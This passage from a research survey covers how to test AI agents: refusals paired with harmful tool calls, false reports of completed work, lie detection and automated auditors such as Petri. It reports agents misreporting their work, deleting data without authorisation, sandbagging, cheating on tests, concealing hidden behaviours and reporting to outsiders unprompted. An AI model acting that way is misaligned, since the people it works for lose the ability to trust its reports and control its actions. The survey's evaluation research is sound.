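The encouraging prompt alone had no consistent effect. Making the tools visible reduced refusals in all eight models, even though the instructions called for prose. By the last stage, the refusal rate had fallen by 15.5 percentage points for Gemma-4-12B and by 84.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B. In plain chat, seven of the eight models had refused at least 89% of the requests, so chat scores barely distinguished them. With tools, the refusal rates of all eight ranged from 10% to 79%. Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that some of the difference may come from the scoring, because a judge model scored the chat replies while a program checked the other runs for particular tool calls.

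For someone who has only chat results, the most useful figure is the share of refused requests that the same model would act on if it had tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) measured this share for five open-weight models. It ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B, although the two had refused similar shares of harmful requests in chat (67% and 75%). But Command R made tool calls on only 40% of harmless requests and 11% of harmful ones, and every call it made on a harmful request was unsafe. Its low figure is therefore weak evidence that it could distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones. The prompts for the tool runs also named specific tools, so wording may explain part of the result.

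### Why words and actions come apart

Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that safety training mostly rewards models for what they write, and may affect their choice of tool calls less. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) similarly describes training models to refuse unsafe inputs as a method that developers carried over from chatbots. Nawal and colleagues taught models to refuse in plain text, and in three cases the model then made fewer harmful tool calls, though some remained, while still using tools for legitimate requests. The evidence suggests that refusing in words and refusing in action are partly connected, more strongly in some models than in others.

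Blocking an unsafe action does not necessarily stop an agent from attempting it. *When Saying "No" Is Not Enough*, by Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), reports that agents built on several models wrote refusals in line with policy while still proposing unsafe tool calls. Some kept proposing them after a refusal even when software prevented execution. In the GAP runs, no model attempted significantly fewer forbidden calls when software was blocking them, although the test could have missed a reduction of less than about ten percentage points. A tester who sees a refusal and finds no damage may therefore credit the agent with holding back when a permission check stopped the action.

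### Have newer models closed the gap?

*Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of results from later in 2026. The researchers gave 30 models plainly unethical workplace requests, such as an order to hide female applicants from a hiring system, in five languages. In 16,822 of 194,368 completed runs, the models responded with tool calls that could have had some effect. A judge model classified 8.57% of those cases as pairing a harmful action with a refusal or an ethical objection. When the researchers replayed these calls in a simulated company, 69% changed its files or records.

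The 8.57% figure is uncertain. One of the researchers labelled 83 Portuguese cases by hand, and only two-thirds of those the judge had put in this category belonged there. The judge also missed some cases that did belong. Correcting for both kinds of error gives an estimate of 12.9%, with a plausible range from 5% to 24%.

This figure is a share of tool calls, so it can't be compared directly with GPT-5.2's 79.3%, which is a share of refusals. About 1,440 runs paired a harmful action with a refusal or objection, while some 176,600 contained no tool call. If most of the runs without a call were refusals, roughly one refusal in a hundred came with a harmful action. That is much more reassuring than the GAP results, but the difference could be because *Lumen-bench* used no jailbreaks and half its runs had a system prompt with explicit ethical instructions.

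In *Lumen-bench*, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 made no substantive tool calls in 6,480 runs each. Gemini 3.1 Pro also completed all 110 of the legitimate tasks that Bonás and colleagues set as a control, so an inability to use tools does not explain its result. These results suggest that some recent closed models handle blunt requests well. They do not show that GPT-5.4 has fixed GPT-5.2's problem, because GPT-5.2's worst results came from jailbreaks and a prompt that pushed it to use tools. Among newer open-weight models, the refusal rates of Gemma-4-12B and Gemma-4-31B still fell by 15.5 and 27.3 percentage points when Rodríguez and colleagues gave them tools. None of these studies tested the models that led the field at the end of 2026.

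### What a refusal is evidence of

A refusal is only indirect evidence of what the agent did. A test oracle that passes every run with a refusal is unsound, because the agent took the forbidden action in some of those runs. Failing every run with harmful words would wrongly fail some runs, since Mistral 7B sometimes described a way around the bank's rules without carrying it out.

The account agent's developer could measure how far to trust a refusal by collecting 200 conversations in which the agent refused to delete a record and looking up each record in the database. If all 200 records were still there, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence, using the rule of three, that the agent deletes the record anyway in fewer than 1.5% of refusals in conversations of that kind. A tester with only a chat window could then reasonably treat a refusal as good evidence that the record survived.

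The estimate would hold only for the same model, tools and system prompt. In the GAP runs, changing a few sentences of the system prompt raised GPT-5.2's rate of forbidden calls from 27% to 84%.

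## Can an agent's report of its own work serve as evidence?

A tester who can't see what the account agent did can ask it. After the refund, the tester might write "Are both of my records still there?" and pass the run if the agent says yes. The agent then becomes part of the test oracle, because the verdict depends on its report of its own work.

### Four runs behind one answer

Suppose the agent replies, "I've checked, and both records are still there." At least four different runs could end with that sentence.

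| Run | Tool trace | Database | Agent's judgment when it replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| True report | A lookup that returns both records | Both records | Both are there |
| Honest mistake | A lookup that returns an out-of-date copy of both records | One record | Both are there |
| Claim with no basis | No lookup | One record | None |
| Knowing falsehood | A lookup that returns one record | One record | One is missing |

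Nothing in the transcript distinguishes these four runs. Checking the database separates the true report from the other three. The trace identifies the claim with no basis, because it contains no record of the check the agent mentions. The trace also shows what each lookup returned, which can make it seem likely that the agent knowingly reported something false, but an agent that misread the result would leave the same trace.

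Text alone can expose a false report if the report contradicts something the tester already knows. In April 2025 the research lab Transluce published a study of a pre-release version of OpenAI's model o3, which reported actions it had never taken, including running code, which it had no tool to do. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, note that OpenAI traced such claims to graders that, during training, had rewarded attempts that looked successful.

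### False reports in real work

In July 2025 a user of the coding platform Replit reported that its agent had deleted a production database without authorisation and had fabricated data and test results to conceal failures. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites the case as evidence that agents deceive people outside the laboratory. That evidence is the user's own account. A user can see that a database is gone, but it is harder to establish that the agent invented test results to hide something.

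*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) counts 679 user complaints, 10.3% of its collection, that an agent misrepresented what it had done. One user found that an agent had reported finishing 15 files when one was still unfinished. Complaints can't show how often agents misreport their work, because users complain only about the false reports they notice.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled reports from real coding sessions whether or not anyone had complained. They compared 435 reports with the conversation and tool records that preceded them. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%).

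They also analysed 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated what the work had achieved, and only 3.8% misdescribed which actions the agent had taken or what a particular action had changed. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded to the wrong repository. The user noticed because the original request still showed conflicts. A tester who asked this agent to list its actions might have received an accurate list and still wrongly concluded that the task was complete.

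### Tasks with a known answer

In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks, each with an obstacle that an honest agent would mention, such as a broken file reader or a document that did not exist. They could then detect many false reports by reading the final reply. When the file reader was broken, between 27.5% (GPT-4.1) and 97.5% (Kimi-K2) of replies did not report the failure. When asked to download a file they could not obtain, some models wrote a fake one and presented it as the original.

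Guo and colleagues define this behaviour with a function $\Phi$ that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. For a goal $g$, a final report $R_f$ and the full run $\tau$, an agent deceives its user when

$$\Phi(R_f, g) > \Phi(\tau, g)$$

The definition covers any report that indicates success when the run failed, regardless of what the agent knew, so it includes honest mistakes as well as lies.

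Because the researchers had created the obstacle, they could judge most replies without a log of the agent's actions. A tester with only a chat window can't break the account agent's tools, but can ask it to summarise an invoice that doesn't exist. If the agent gave a confident summary, the tester could prove it false from the transcript alone. Such a test provides less evidence about tasks the agent can complete. Some of the researchers' tasks also required a fixed format, such as multiple choice, which made concealment more frequent.

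### The value of a claim of success

A report can be informative even if the agent sometimes gives false ones. Let $s$ be the share of runs that succeed and $q$ the share of failed runs that end with a claim of success. If every successful run also ends with such a claim, the probability that a claim is true is

$$\frac{s}{s + (1-s)q}$$

If some successful runs end without a claim, the probability is lower.

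Two studies supply figures for this formula. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations about tasks such as refunds and flight changes. A program compared the final state of the environment with the state a correct run would have produced. Smyth and colleagues asked 12 models to review collections of documents or code and to report how they had scoped the review. The researchers then searched the tool records for text from each file and counted a file as opened if even one line unique to it had reached the agent.

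| Task | Runs that succeeded | Failed runs with a claim of success | Highest probability that a claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service | 78% | 45% | 89% |
| Retail service | 78% | 47% | 88% |
| Telecom service | 89% | 3% | 99.6% |
| Opening every file in a review | 32% | 53% | 47% |

For an airline agent, a claim of success therefore raises the probability that the task succeeded from 78% to at most 89%. That is some evidence, but too little to justify skipping the database check for a large refund. In the file reviews, an agent's claim that it had covered everything was more likely to be false than true.

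The telecom agents may have been more reliable because the simulated customer could also check the state of the system. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, since telecom was the only one of the three settings where the customer could do so. The customer-service figures also depend on a program that searched closing messages for phrases like "successfully" or "all set". Human readers agreed with the program on 92% of the sampled messages it had labelled as false claims.

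Counting only explicit false claims would make some agents look more honest than they are. Smyth and colleagues found that Grok-4.6 falsely claimed full coverage in only 10% of its incomplete reviews, but in another 66% it didn't mention the gap. Across all models, 80% of incomplete reviews were misleading in one of these two ways. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. The researchers designed the five review tasks to be demanding, so the rates may be lower for easier work.

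Newer training has not removed the problem. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI had reported reducing o3's false claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still claimed to have completed 48% of the reviews they had left incomplete.

How reliable an agent's report is can also depend on its instructions. Xu and colleagues gave nine models 1,532 tasks in two versions, one neutral and one with an added reason or opportunity to deceive, such as a deadline, a reward or weak checking. In long tasks, Grok 4.5 deceived in 3% of neutral runs and 99.6% of the others. Claude Opus 5 went from 58% to 83%, so the neutral test alone would have wrongly suggested that Grok was the more honest of the two under pressure. A language model judged these runs using the facts each agent had received, and it agreed with human annotators on 97% of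 a sample.

### Judging the report from its wording

Advani also had five language models judge whether the customer-service agents had completed their tasks. He scored the judges by AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false claim a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives 0.5. No judge exceeded 0.65, even with the tool results and the full task specification, because the judges tended to treat confident closing language as evidence of success.

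A simple classifier that counted words and word pairs in the closing message reached about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen, so false claims are worded somewhat differently from true ones. But when Advani trained such classifiers on airline conversations and tested them on retail ones, or the reverse, the average fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. A tester of the account agent would need examples with known outcomes from similar conversations, and someone with database access would have to supply them.

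### Honesty bugs

A false report doesn't show that an agent was dishonest. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for testing honesty separately. It defines an "honesty bug" as an explicit claim that conflicts with the agent's own judgment at the time, in a situation that requires faithful communication.

For an input $x$, $F(x) = 1$ means that the situation requires faithful communication. The output is $y$, and $j_p$ is the agent's judgment about a proposition $p$ at the time of reporting. The function $S$ returns 1 if a judgment or output affirms $p$ and 0 if it denies $p$. There is an honesty bug when

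$$F(x) = 1 \;\wedge\; \exists p:\; S(j_p, p) \neq S(y, p)$$

Comparing the agent's judgment with its output works only where both take a clear position on $p$. The account agent has an honesty bug if it has concluded that a record is missing but replies that both are there, but not if it gives that reply because it trusted an out-of-date lookup. The claim with no basis is harder to classify, because the agent may have no judgment about the records. It could still have an honesty bug if it judges that it never checked but writes "I've checked".

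A report can also be true but dishonest. If an agent wrongly believes a test failed and reports that it passed, it has an honesty bug even though its report is true. Bluffing in a game whose rules permit it is not an honesty bug, because the game doesn't require faithful communication.

The definition of an honesty bug excludes omissions and implied claims, so an agent that deletes a record and mentions only the refund doesn't have one, however serious the deletion. This is a good reason for testers to ask questions. If a tester asks "Did you delete anything?" and the agent says no, it has made an explicit claim that someone can check.

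The framework's main difficulty is finding an oracle for the agent's judgment. Xiao and colleagues call the original written reasoning from the same run direct evidence, assuming that it represents the model's judgment. That assumption is disputed, and many testers can't obtain the reasoning. They can get indirect evidence, such as answers to later questions, through a chat window. But the agent's judgment may have changed since the report, so the tester must justify treating a later answer as evidence of the earlier judgment. When the evidence is insufficient, the verdict is "inconclusive", which does not count as a pass.

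Xiao and colleagues propose a research programme and report no experiments. They leave open how to tell whether a set of honesty tests is adequate, how to validate indirect oracles, and whether questioning an agent changes its behaviour. Their framework would probably return "inconclusive" for most false reports if the tester had only text.

### Asking again

The simplest follow-up is to ask the agent whether its report was true. This worked poorly on older models. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3.5 reaffirmed its lies in more than 80% of follow-up answers and never admitted lying when asked "Did you just lie?"

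Developers can train models to report when they have broken instructions or taken shortcuts, and OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method for doing so. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of that work, reports five tests of whether a version of GPT-5 would admit to making something up. The model made something up and confessed in 39.2% of cases, and made something up without confessing in 2.9%, so it confessed about 93% of the time when it had made something up. It also confessed falsely in 11% of cases, so about one confession in five was wrong. A model trained this way still won't confess to a mistake it doesn't know it has made.

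A tester can also ask the same question several times from the same point in the conversation. If the answers conflict, at least one is false. Agreement is harder to interpret because the answers may share a source of error. If an agent gives a false answer 30% of the time and each answer is independent, the chance of five false answers in a row is about 0.2%. But if every answer relies on the same out-of-date lookup, all five will be false. Repetition is therefore better at exposing guesses than honest mistakes or consistent lies.

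Questions that lead the agent to recheck its work may be more useful. In one case that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent reported that a list of pending tasks had grown from 6 to 14. When the user asked how, the agent listed the files, counted 10 and corrected its report. But the user already had a reason to doubt the number. Since the researchers selected cases in which the agent eventually admitted or corrected the problem, their data can't show how often a challenge succeeds.

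### Unrelated questions

Pacchiardi and colleagues tried to detect lies without relying on a confession. Their method has three steps:

1. After a suspected lie, the tester asks one of 48 fixed yes-or-no questions. Some concern lying, some are factual, and others have no clear answer, such as a request to pick randomly between yes and no.
2. The tester returns the conversation to the point just after the suspected lie and asks the next question, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.
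3. A classifier converts the answers into a probability that the model lied.

If $a_i$ is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the classifier calculates

$$P(\text{lie}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_i w_i a_i)}}$$

The researchers fitted the weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$ to answers that GPT-3.5 gave after lies and after true statements. They counted a wrong answer as a lie only if the model answered the same question correctly under an ordinary prompt.

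The detector separated lies from true answers almost perfectly when GPT-3.5 was instructed to lie, even on new topics. It also worked on versions of GPT-3 trained to lie. Its AUROC was 0.76 for lies that served a goal, such as selling a phone with a poor battery. It was only 0.42, worse than guessing, when a model agreed with a user's wrong answer.

When the researchers replaced a truthful model's answers with false ones, the detector still gave a low probability of lying. It therefore seemed to respond to the model's disposition to lie rather than to false answers. Such a detector might help distinguish lies from honest mistakes in an agent's account of its work, but it could miss an agent that had lied once and would answer truthfully afterwards.

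The detector worked better when it used the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no" instead of the answers themselves. With the questions about lying, this raised its AUROC on goal-directed lies from 0.71 to 0.85. A chat window doesn't provide those probabilities, and it may not let the tester return to an earlier point in the conversation.

The method has also worked poorly on newer models that conceal something they learned in training. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute built 13 models with hidden behaviours, such as deliberately underperforming in mathematics. The models acknowledged these behaviours in their written reasoning but denied them in their replies. The researchers retrained the unrelated-questions detector for each model and gave it the answer probabilities. They measured its balanced accuracy, which is the average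 of the share of lies it caught and the share of honest answers it cleared. The median was 0.85 when the original models were told to lie, but 0.50, the same as chance, on the models trained to conceal.

Training may not be the only cause. Cooney and colleagues also instructed ordinary models to conceal what they knew about a user's gender, and the detector again performed near chance. The method's accuracy on instructed lies rose with capability across 31 models, so greater capability alone did not defeat it. The models that lied after training were all versions of two closely related systems, so other models may behave differently. Neither study tested false reports about tool calls, so a tester would need to validate the method on runs with known outcomes before using it on the account agent.

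### Effects of questioning

Small changes in wording can alter how honestly a model answers. After a model lied, Pacchiardi and colleagues gave it one of two similar instructions to answer the next questions truthfully or correctly. The model then lied 1% of the time after one instruction and 28% after the other. Questions may also suggest to an agent that someone is testing it. Partly for that reason, Smyth and colleagues asked for an account of the review in the original request rather than questioning the agent separately after the task.

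Questioning an agent can also change the evidence. In the cases that Yang and colleagues followed, dealing with a challenged claim took an average of 35 tool calls. The agent that had uploaded its work to the wrong repository later uploaded it to the right one, where anyone who checked only afterwards would have found it. The account agent might restore a deleted record from a backup when the tester asks about it, then truthfully reply that both records are there. The database might then show no sign of the violation, so a tester who can arrange access should save a copy of the database before asking the first question.

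## How far can better conversational tests go?

A tester can find some faults without relying on the agent's own claims, or even knowing the right answer. One way is to compare the agent's answers across conversations that should end the same way. Another is to use software to hold far more conversations than people could, and to simulate the tools and records that a scenario needs.

### Comparing related conversations

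Metamorphic testing is a technique for cases in which nobody can easily check a single output. Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018), in *Metamorphic Testing*, explain it with a program $f$ that finds the shortest path between two points, $a$ and $b$, in a large network $G$. Checking one answer could mean trying every route, and the number of routes grows exponentially with the network. But the shortest path must have the same length in both directions:

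$$|f(G, a, b)| = |f(G, b, a)|$$

If the program gives a length of 12 one way and 13 the other, it has a fault, even though the tester doesn't know the right length. A property like this, which any correct system must have across two or more inputs and their outputs, is called a metamorphic relation. Chen and colleagues report that one simple relation exposed more than 100 faults in two popular C compilers.

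The tester of the account agent can use the same idea. She uses one account to complain about a double charge, then sends the same complaint from a second account that differs only in the customer's name. The table gives this relation and two others.

| What the tester changes | What should stay the same | A fault this can catch | A fault that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's name | The refund and the identity checks | The agent demands extra identification from only one customer | It demands needless identification from both |
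| The order of two requests, for a refund and a new address | Both get done | It forgets whichever request comes second | It never updates the address |
| "Duplicate" becomes "charged twice" | The records it lists when asked afterwards | It deletes the old record only after "duplicate" | It deletes the old record after every refund |

The faults in the last column pass because they affect both conversations equally. The third relation also depends on the agent listing the records truthfully. A relation is useful only if a correct agent would satisfy it. If the second request were for an account closure, a correct agent's results could depend on the order of the requests, since a closed account may not be able to receive a refund.

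Metamorphic relations compare runs, so the agent's randomness is a problem here too, and the tester has to compare rates over many conversations. Suppose the agent demands extra identification from 10% of customers with one name and 20% of those with another. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, the tester needs about 200 conversations per name for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If the rates were 10% and 12%, she would need about 3,800 per name.

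### Comparing two agents

In differential testing, a tester gives two systems the same input and investigates any difference in their outputs. Barr and colleagues list a previous version of a system as one possible source of an oracle, which is a way to judge whether an output is correct. A company about to update its account agent could send 1,000 complaints to both the old and new versions, or to the new version and an agent built on another developer's model. When the responses differ, someone still has to work out which agent is wrong, and sometimes neither is wrong.

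Comparing the two agents cannot reveal errors that both make. Suppose each agent mishandles 5% of conversations. If their failures are independent, both fail in only 0.25% of conversations, and the comparison can expose 95% of each agent's failures. If four-fifths of each agent's failures are identical to the other's, it can expose only 20%.

Two models that learned from similar text are likely to share errors, and more likely still if one is an update of the other. Comparing versions is therefore a good way to find faults that an update introduced but a poor way to find older ones. For example, if the old account agent also deleted records because of the word "duplicate", both versions would behave the same way and the comparison would miss the fault.

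### Automated auditors

Writing scenarios and holding long conversations takes people a lot of time. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that hands most of this work to language models. A Petri audit has four parts:

1. **Scenario.** A researcher describes in a few sentences what to investigate, such as whether a customer-service agent hides its mistakes.
2. **Auditor.** A language model plans the audit, writes a system prompt for the model under test, invents tools for it and sends it messages as a user would.
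3. **Target.** The model under test replies or makes a tool call. No real tool runs. The auditor writes a plausible result, and the conversation continues. The auditor can also go back to an earlier point and try a different approach.
4. **Judge.** Another language model reads the transcript and scores it for deception, power-seeking and other behaviours.

Everything in this loop is text, but the auditor has more access than someone chatting with the model. It controls the system prompt and the tools, and it sees every tool call because it has to supply the result. Petri therefore shows how a model behaves in the role of an agent that the auditor invented. A tester who could only chat with the real account agent could still use an auditor to write messages and a judge to read replies, but neither would see what the agent did with its tools.

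Petri has developed quickly. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used 181 scenarios, two auditor models and three judges, which gave 362 transcripts and 1,086 scores for each target. Version 3.0 followed in May 2026, when the nonprofit Meridian Labs took over development (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). An add-on called Dish now runs the target inside the software it would use in a real deployment. According to Meridian Labs, the target gets its real system prompt and tool definitions instead of ones the auditor wrote.

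A companion tool, described in *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), measures how often a model shows one chosen behaviour. It generates many scenarios around the behaviour and reports the share of conversations in which the behaviour is strong. Gupta and colleagues tested it on ten models, each given an odd habit through a system prompt. In nine cases, it scored the altered model clearly higher than the original. The exception was self-promotion, which the original model did just as often.

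### What the audits found, and at what price

The audits have found specific and serious problems. In the tests for version 2.0, Grok 4 repeatedly took unrequested actions and then misrepresented them when questioned, more often than any other model. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results overall. Anthropic cautions that the scores are meaningful mainly for comparing models. The absolute values depend on how many scenarios give the target a chance to misbehave, so a deception score of 0.05 doesn't mean that a model deceives one user in 20.

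Auditors can also run comparisons much like metamorphic tests. Anthropic used Petri to study when models report wrongdoing to outsiders without permission, changing one feature of a fictional company at a time. Models reported less often when the system prompt gave them less freedom to act and when the company's leaders were not involved. But some still tried to report a company whose "wrongdoing" was explicitly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. A model that was only trying to prevent harm would have no reason to do this. Auditors can notice this problem without first settling when a model should report real wrongdoing.

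Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* that an ordinary Petri audit of up to 30 turns cost between $0.83 and $1.53, depending on the target and excluding the judge. Auditing all 149 of their scenarios would therefore cost roughly $120 to $230. They also tried a refined version in which a copy of the target criticises each of the auditor's moves and the auditor rewrites them to look more like real use. This version costs an estimated $19 to $34 per audit with efficient software.

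The refined audits found different problems. In one scenario, the target was a shopping assistant on an illegal drug marketplace. The ordinary auditor openly described the marketplace that way and asked for drugs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused nine times. The refined auditor wrote a system prompt that read like normal shop software and posed as a customer who wanted sellers with good reviews. Sonnet searched the listings and returned a ranked table of sellers, then corrected itself one turn later. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 refused both versions.

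Other results moved in both directions. The number of transcripts with marked unrequested initiative fell from 13 to 5 for GPT-5.5, partly because the refined audits rarely put the model under the kind of pressure that had provoked drastic action. The number with marked misreporting or similar lapses rose from 5 to 14 for Opus 4.8. In one, it told a director that a notice had gone to two people, although it had no email tool and had only written a file. A model can look better or worse depending on the auditor's style, so a clean set of audits is weak evidence of how it would respond to approaches the auditor never tried.

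Persistence also helps. When Ahlqvist and colleagues spent a similar sum on longer audits with several attempts each, the worst attempt scored higher for misbehaviour than the refined audit. This is partly because they picked the worst of several attempts, which is sensible when the aim is to refute a claim of good behaviour.

A test that finds no misbehavior is harder to interpret. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* reports no clear case of code sabotage in 160 audits of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, ten in each of 16 scenarios. If the audits were independent, the rule of three would put the sabotage rate in scenarios of that kind below about 1.9%, with 95% confidence. Because the scenarios were repeated, the audits were not fully independent, and the true upper bound is higher.

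### Simulated tools

In 2023, a system called ToolEmu used a language model to imitate tools so that researchers could test agents without building each tool. With this approach, a tester can create any situation in seconds. For example, one sentence is enough to set up a customer with two records, a case that a tester with only a chat window might never find. Simulated tools therefore solve much of the controllability problem.

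They also give good evidence about an agent's choices. If the account agent's model sees two invented records and calls the deletion tool on the older one without asking, that single call refutes the claim that the model never chooses to delete records without permission. This holds even though the record never existed, as long as the model had no sign that it was fictional and the situation could occur in real use.

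The same call is poor evidence about effects. The company's real deletion tool might reject it for lack of a confirmation code, or accept it and delete every linked invoice as well. Without that information, the auditor makes up a plausible result. A simulated lookup also won't return an out-of-date copy of the records unless the auditor includes one, so the tests may miss the honest mistakes that such a copy would cause. No number of simulated runs can establish that all the customer's records survive a refund, because the runs never touch the real database.

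Invented environments can also be inconsistent. In the sabotage study, the ordinary auditor made up new files and a new task each time it repeated a scenario, so five repeats were more like five different audits on one topic. The researchers made the repeats comparable by using a "blueprint", a detailed plan that specifies the system prompt, tools and workspace in advance. The target could still take different paths.

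Making an audit more realistic does not always change its result. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. The target, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had to fix code that could not pass a certain test, and its instructions were not to alter the test. The audits became much harder to tell from real use, but the target's rate of cheating didn't change significantly. This result is mildly encouraging for less realistic simulations, though the study covers one main target and five scenarios, and Kissane and colleagues call it a preliminary step.

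### The judge as a test oracle

The language model that grades the transcripts sometimes passes a run that should fail, or the reverse. Researchers estimate how often this happens by comparing its grades with those given by people.

The best AI judges agree well with human raters. Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand for how strongly a behaviour was present. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs, where 1 means an identical ranking, and the next-best judge reached 0.75. Claude and the researchers agreed most often on transcripts at the extremes. The researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying these models' mistakes, which probably improved the models' agreement with the human labels.

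The choice of judge matters a lot. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared judges with one human rater on 65 transcripts, scoring the extent to which the target had said it was being tested. The average score of two strong judges had a correlation of 0.80 with the rater's scores, but the correlation was only 0.16 for GPT-5.4, which scored many behaviours at once. Even the 0.80 may overstate the agreement, because the rater could read the judges' anonymised explanations while deciding. The researchers did not check the misbehaviour score against human ratings.

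Judges and people also disagree on some plain pass-or-fail verdicts. *TraceDance* (2026), which builds tests of agent behaviour from records of real use, found that a panel of judges gave the same verdict as people in 81.0% of cases. Two people agreed about as often, so some of the disagreement comes from cases that are hard to decide.

Asking a judge repeatedly, like asking an agent repeatedly, reduces random errors but not consistent ones. If a judge has a 70% chance of being right on each reading of a transcript, the majority of five independent readings will be right about 84% of the time. In the tests of *Bloom*, Claude judges almost never changed their scores on a second reading, while GPT-5's scores varied considerably. Claude's consistency doesn't show that its scores are correct.

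Adding a second judge does not remove errors that both judges share. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Petri's judges often use the same underlying models as its targets and may inherit biases, such as favouring certain styles of response. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) therefore treats agreement between two automated judges as corroboration, not as a substitute for human validation.

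Agreement with human raters is also a limited check on the judge, because the raters usually read the same transcript. If the agent deletes something without mentioning it and both the judge and the raters pass the run, their agreement will count as evidence that the judge is accurate.

*OCTAVE* (2026), a test of how well models write computer games, illustrates what can happen when people and the judge look at different things. The judge assessed the games' source code, while people played the games. The judge failed 81 of the 183 requirements that people found satisfied. It passed 46.9% of all requirements, while people passed 75.9%. Yet the two ranked eight systems in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.95. A judge can therefore be useful for choosing between agents even if it is badly wrong about how often they fail.

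### False alarms when failures are rare

A judge's errors distort an estimated failure rate most when real failures are rare. Let $p$ be the true failure rate, $h$ the share of failed runs that the judge flags and $a$ the share of correct runs that it flags by mistake. The share of all runs that it flags is

$$F = ph + (1-p)a$$

Suppose a judge flags 90% of the account agent's failures and only 2% of its correct runs. It would be far better than the judge in *OCTAVE*, which marked 44% of the requirements that people judged satisfied as failed.

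| True failure rate | Share of runs flagged | Share of flags that are real failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.8% | 83% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 31% |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 4% |
| 0.01% | 2.0% | 0.4% |

The flagged share is close to the true failure rate when the agent fails in one conversation in ten, but about 21 times too high when it fails in one in 1,000. An update that cut the failure rate from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 would barely change the flagged share. Two agents' flagged shares could also differ only because one agent writes in a style that sets off more false alarms.

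In principle, the tester can correct for the judge's errors by solving the equation for $p$:

$$p = \frac{F - a}{h - a}$$

But this requires a very precise value for $a$. Suppose the tester checks the judge on 200 correct runs and it wrongly flags four (2%). The 95% confidence interval for $a$ is then about 0.5% to 5%. With 2.1% of runs flagged and $h$ at exactly 90%, the corrected failure rate could be anything from zero to about 1.7%.

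The judge works better as a filter, with someone checking what it flags. In 10,000 conversations with a true failure rate of 0.1%, there are ten failures, and the judge flags nine of them along with about 200 correct runs. Someone with database access can check all of these in a reasonable time and confirm the nine deletions. The work is still laborious, and the sabotage study describes its own checking as "quite arduous" because of the many false alarms. In one of them, Gemini seemed to have committed sabotage by leaving out a test result that would have triggered a safety threshold, but the researchers then saw that its instructions allowed the exclusion and that Gemini had disclosed it.

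The tester also has to check some of the runs that the judge passed. *Beyond Coverage and Kill Scores* (2026), a study of ordinary software, did this for a judge that had accepted nearly every case. Human labels confirmed 48 of the 50 accepted cases in a separate sample. For rare failures, the sample has to be much larger. If the tester checks 300 of the account agent's passed conversations against the database and finds no deletion, the rule of three puts the failure rate among passed conversations below about 1%, so up to 98 of the 9,791 could still contain a deletion that the judge missed.

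## What do tool traces and the environment add?

A tester who can read the account agent's tool trace or database can judge a run by what the agent did instead of what it wrote. Experiments on ordinary software give some idea of how many more faults this finds and how much effort it takes.

### Richer oracles in ordinary software

*What Test Oracle Should I Use for Effective GUI Testing?* (Memon, Banerjee and Nagarajan, 2003) compared 11 test oracles on four programs from an office suite, including a word processor and a spreadsheet. Each oracle compared a program's windows with those of a version that the researchers presumed correct. The researchers made 100 copies of each program, planted one fault in each copy, and ran 600 test cases on every copy. Each test case was a series of user actions, such as clicks.

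The oracles differed in how much they compared and how often. The simplest compared only the button or text field that the test had just used. Others compared the active window, all visible windows, or every window, including hidden ones. Ten of the 11 compared after every action, and the other compared every window once, at the end of the test.

The simplest oracle found a very small share of the faults. Detection improved as the oracles checked more of the screen, then levelled off once they covered all the visible windows. About 1,100 test cases exposed at least one fault under the simplest oracle, compared with almost 2,000 under the richer ones. The richer oracles took more time and storage, except for the one that checked everything once, at the end. It needed little of either and found about as many faults as the oracle that needed the most.

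Since the tests were the same throughout, the extra faults were found by looking at more of the program. The single final check also worked well, which is encouraging for a tester who can only compare a database before and after a conversation. But Memon and colleagues defined a fault as something that appears on the visible screen at some point, which probably explains why looking beyond the visible windows added little. An agent's mistakes may appear in places that nobody thought to check.

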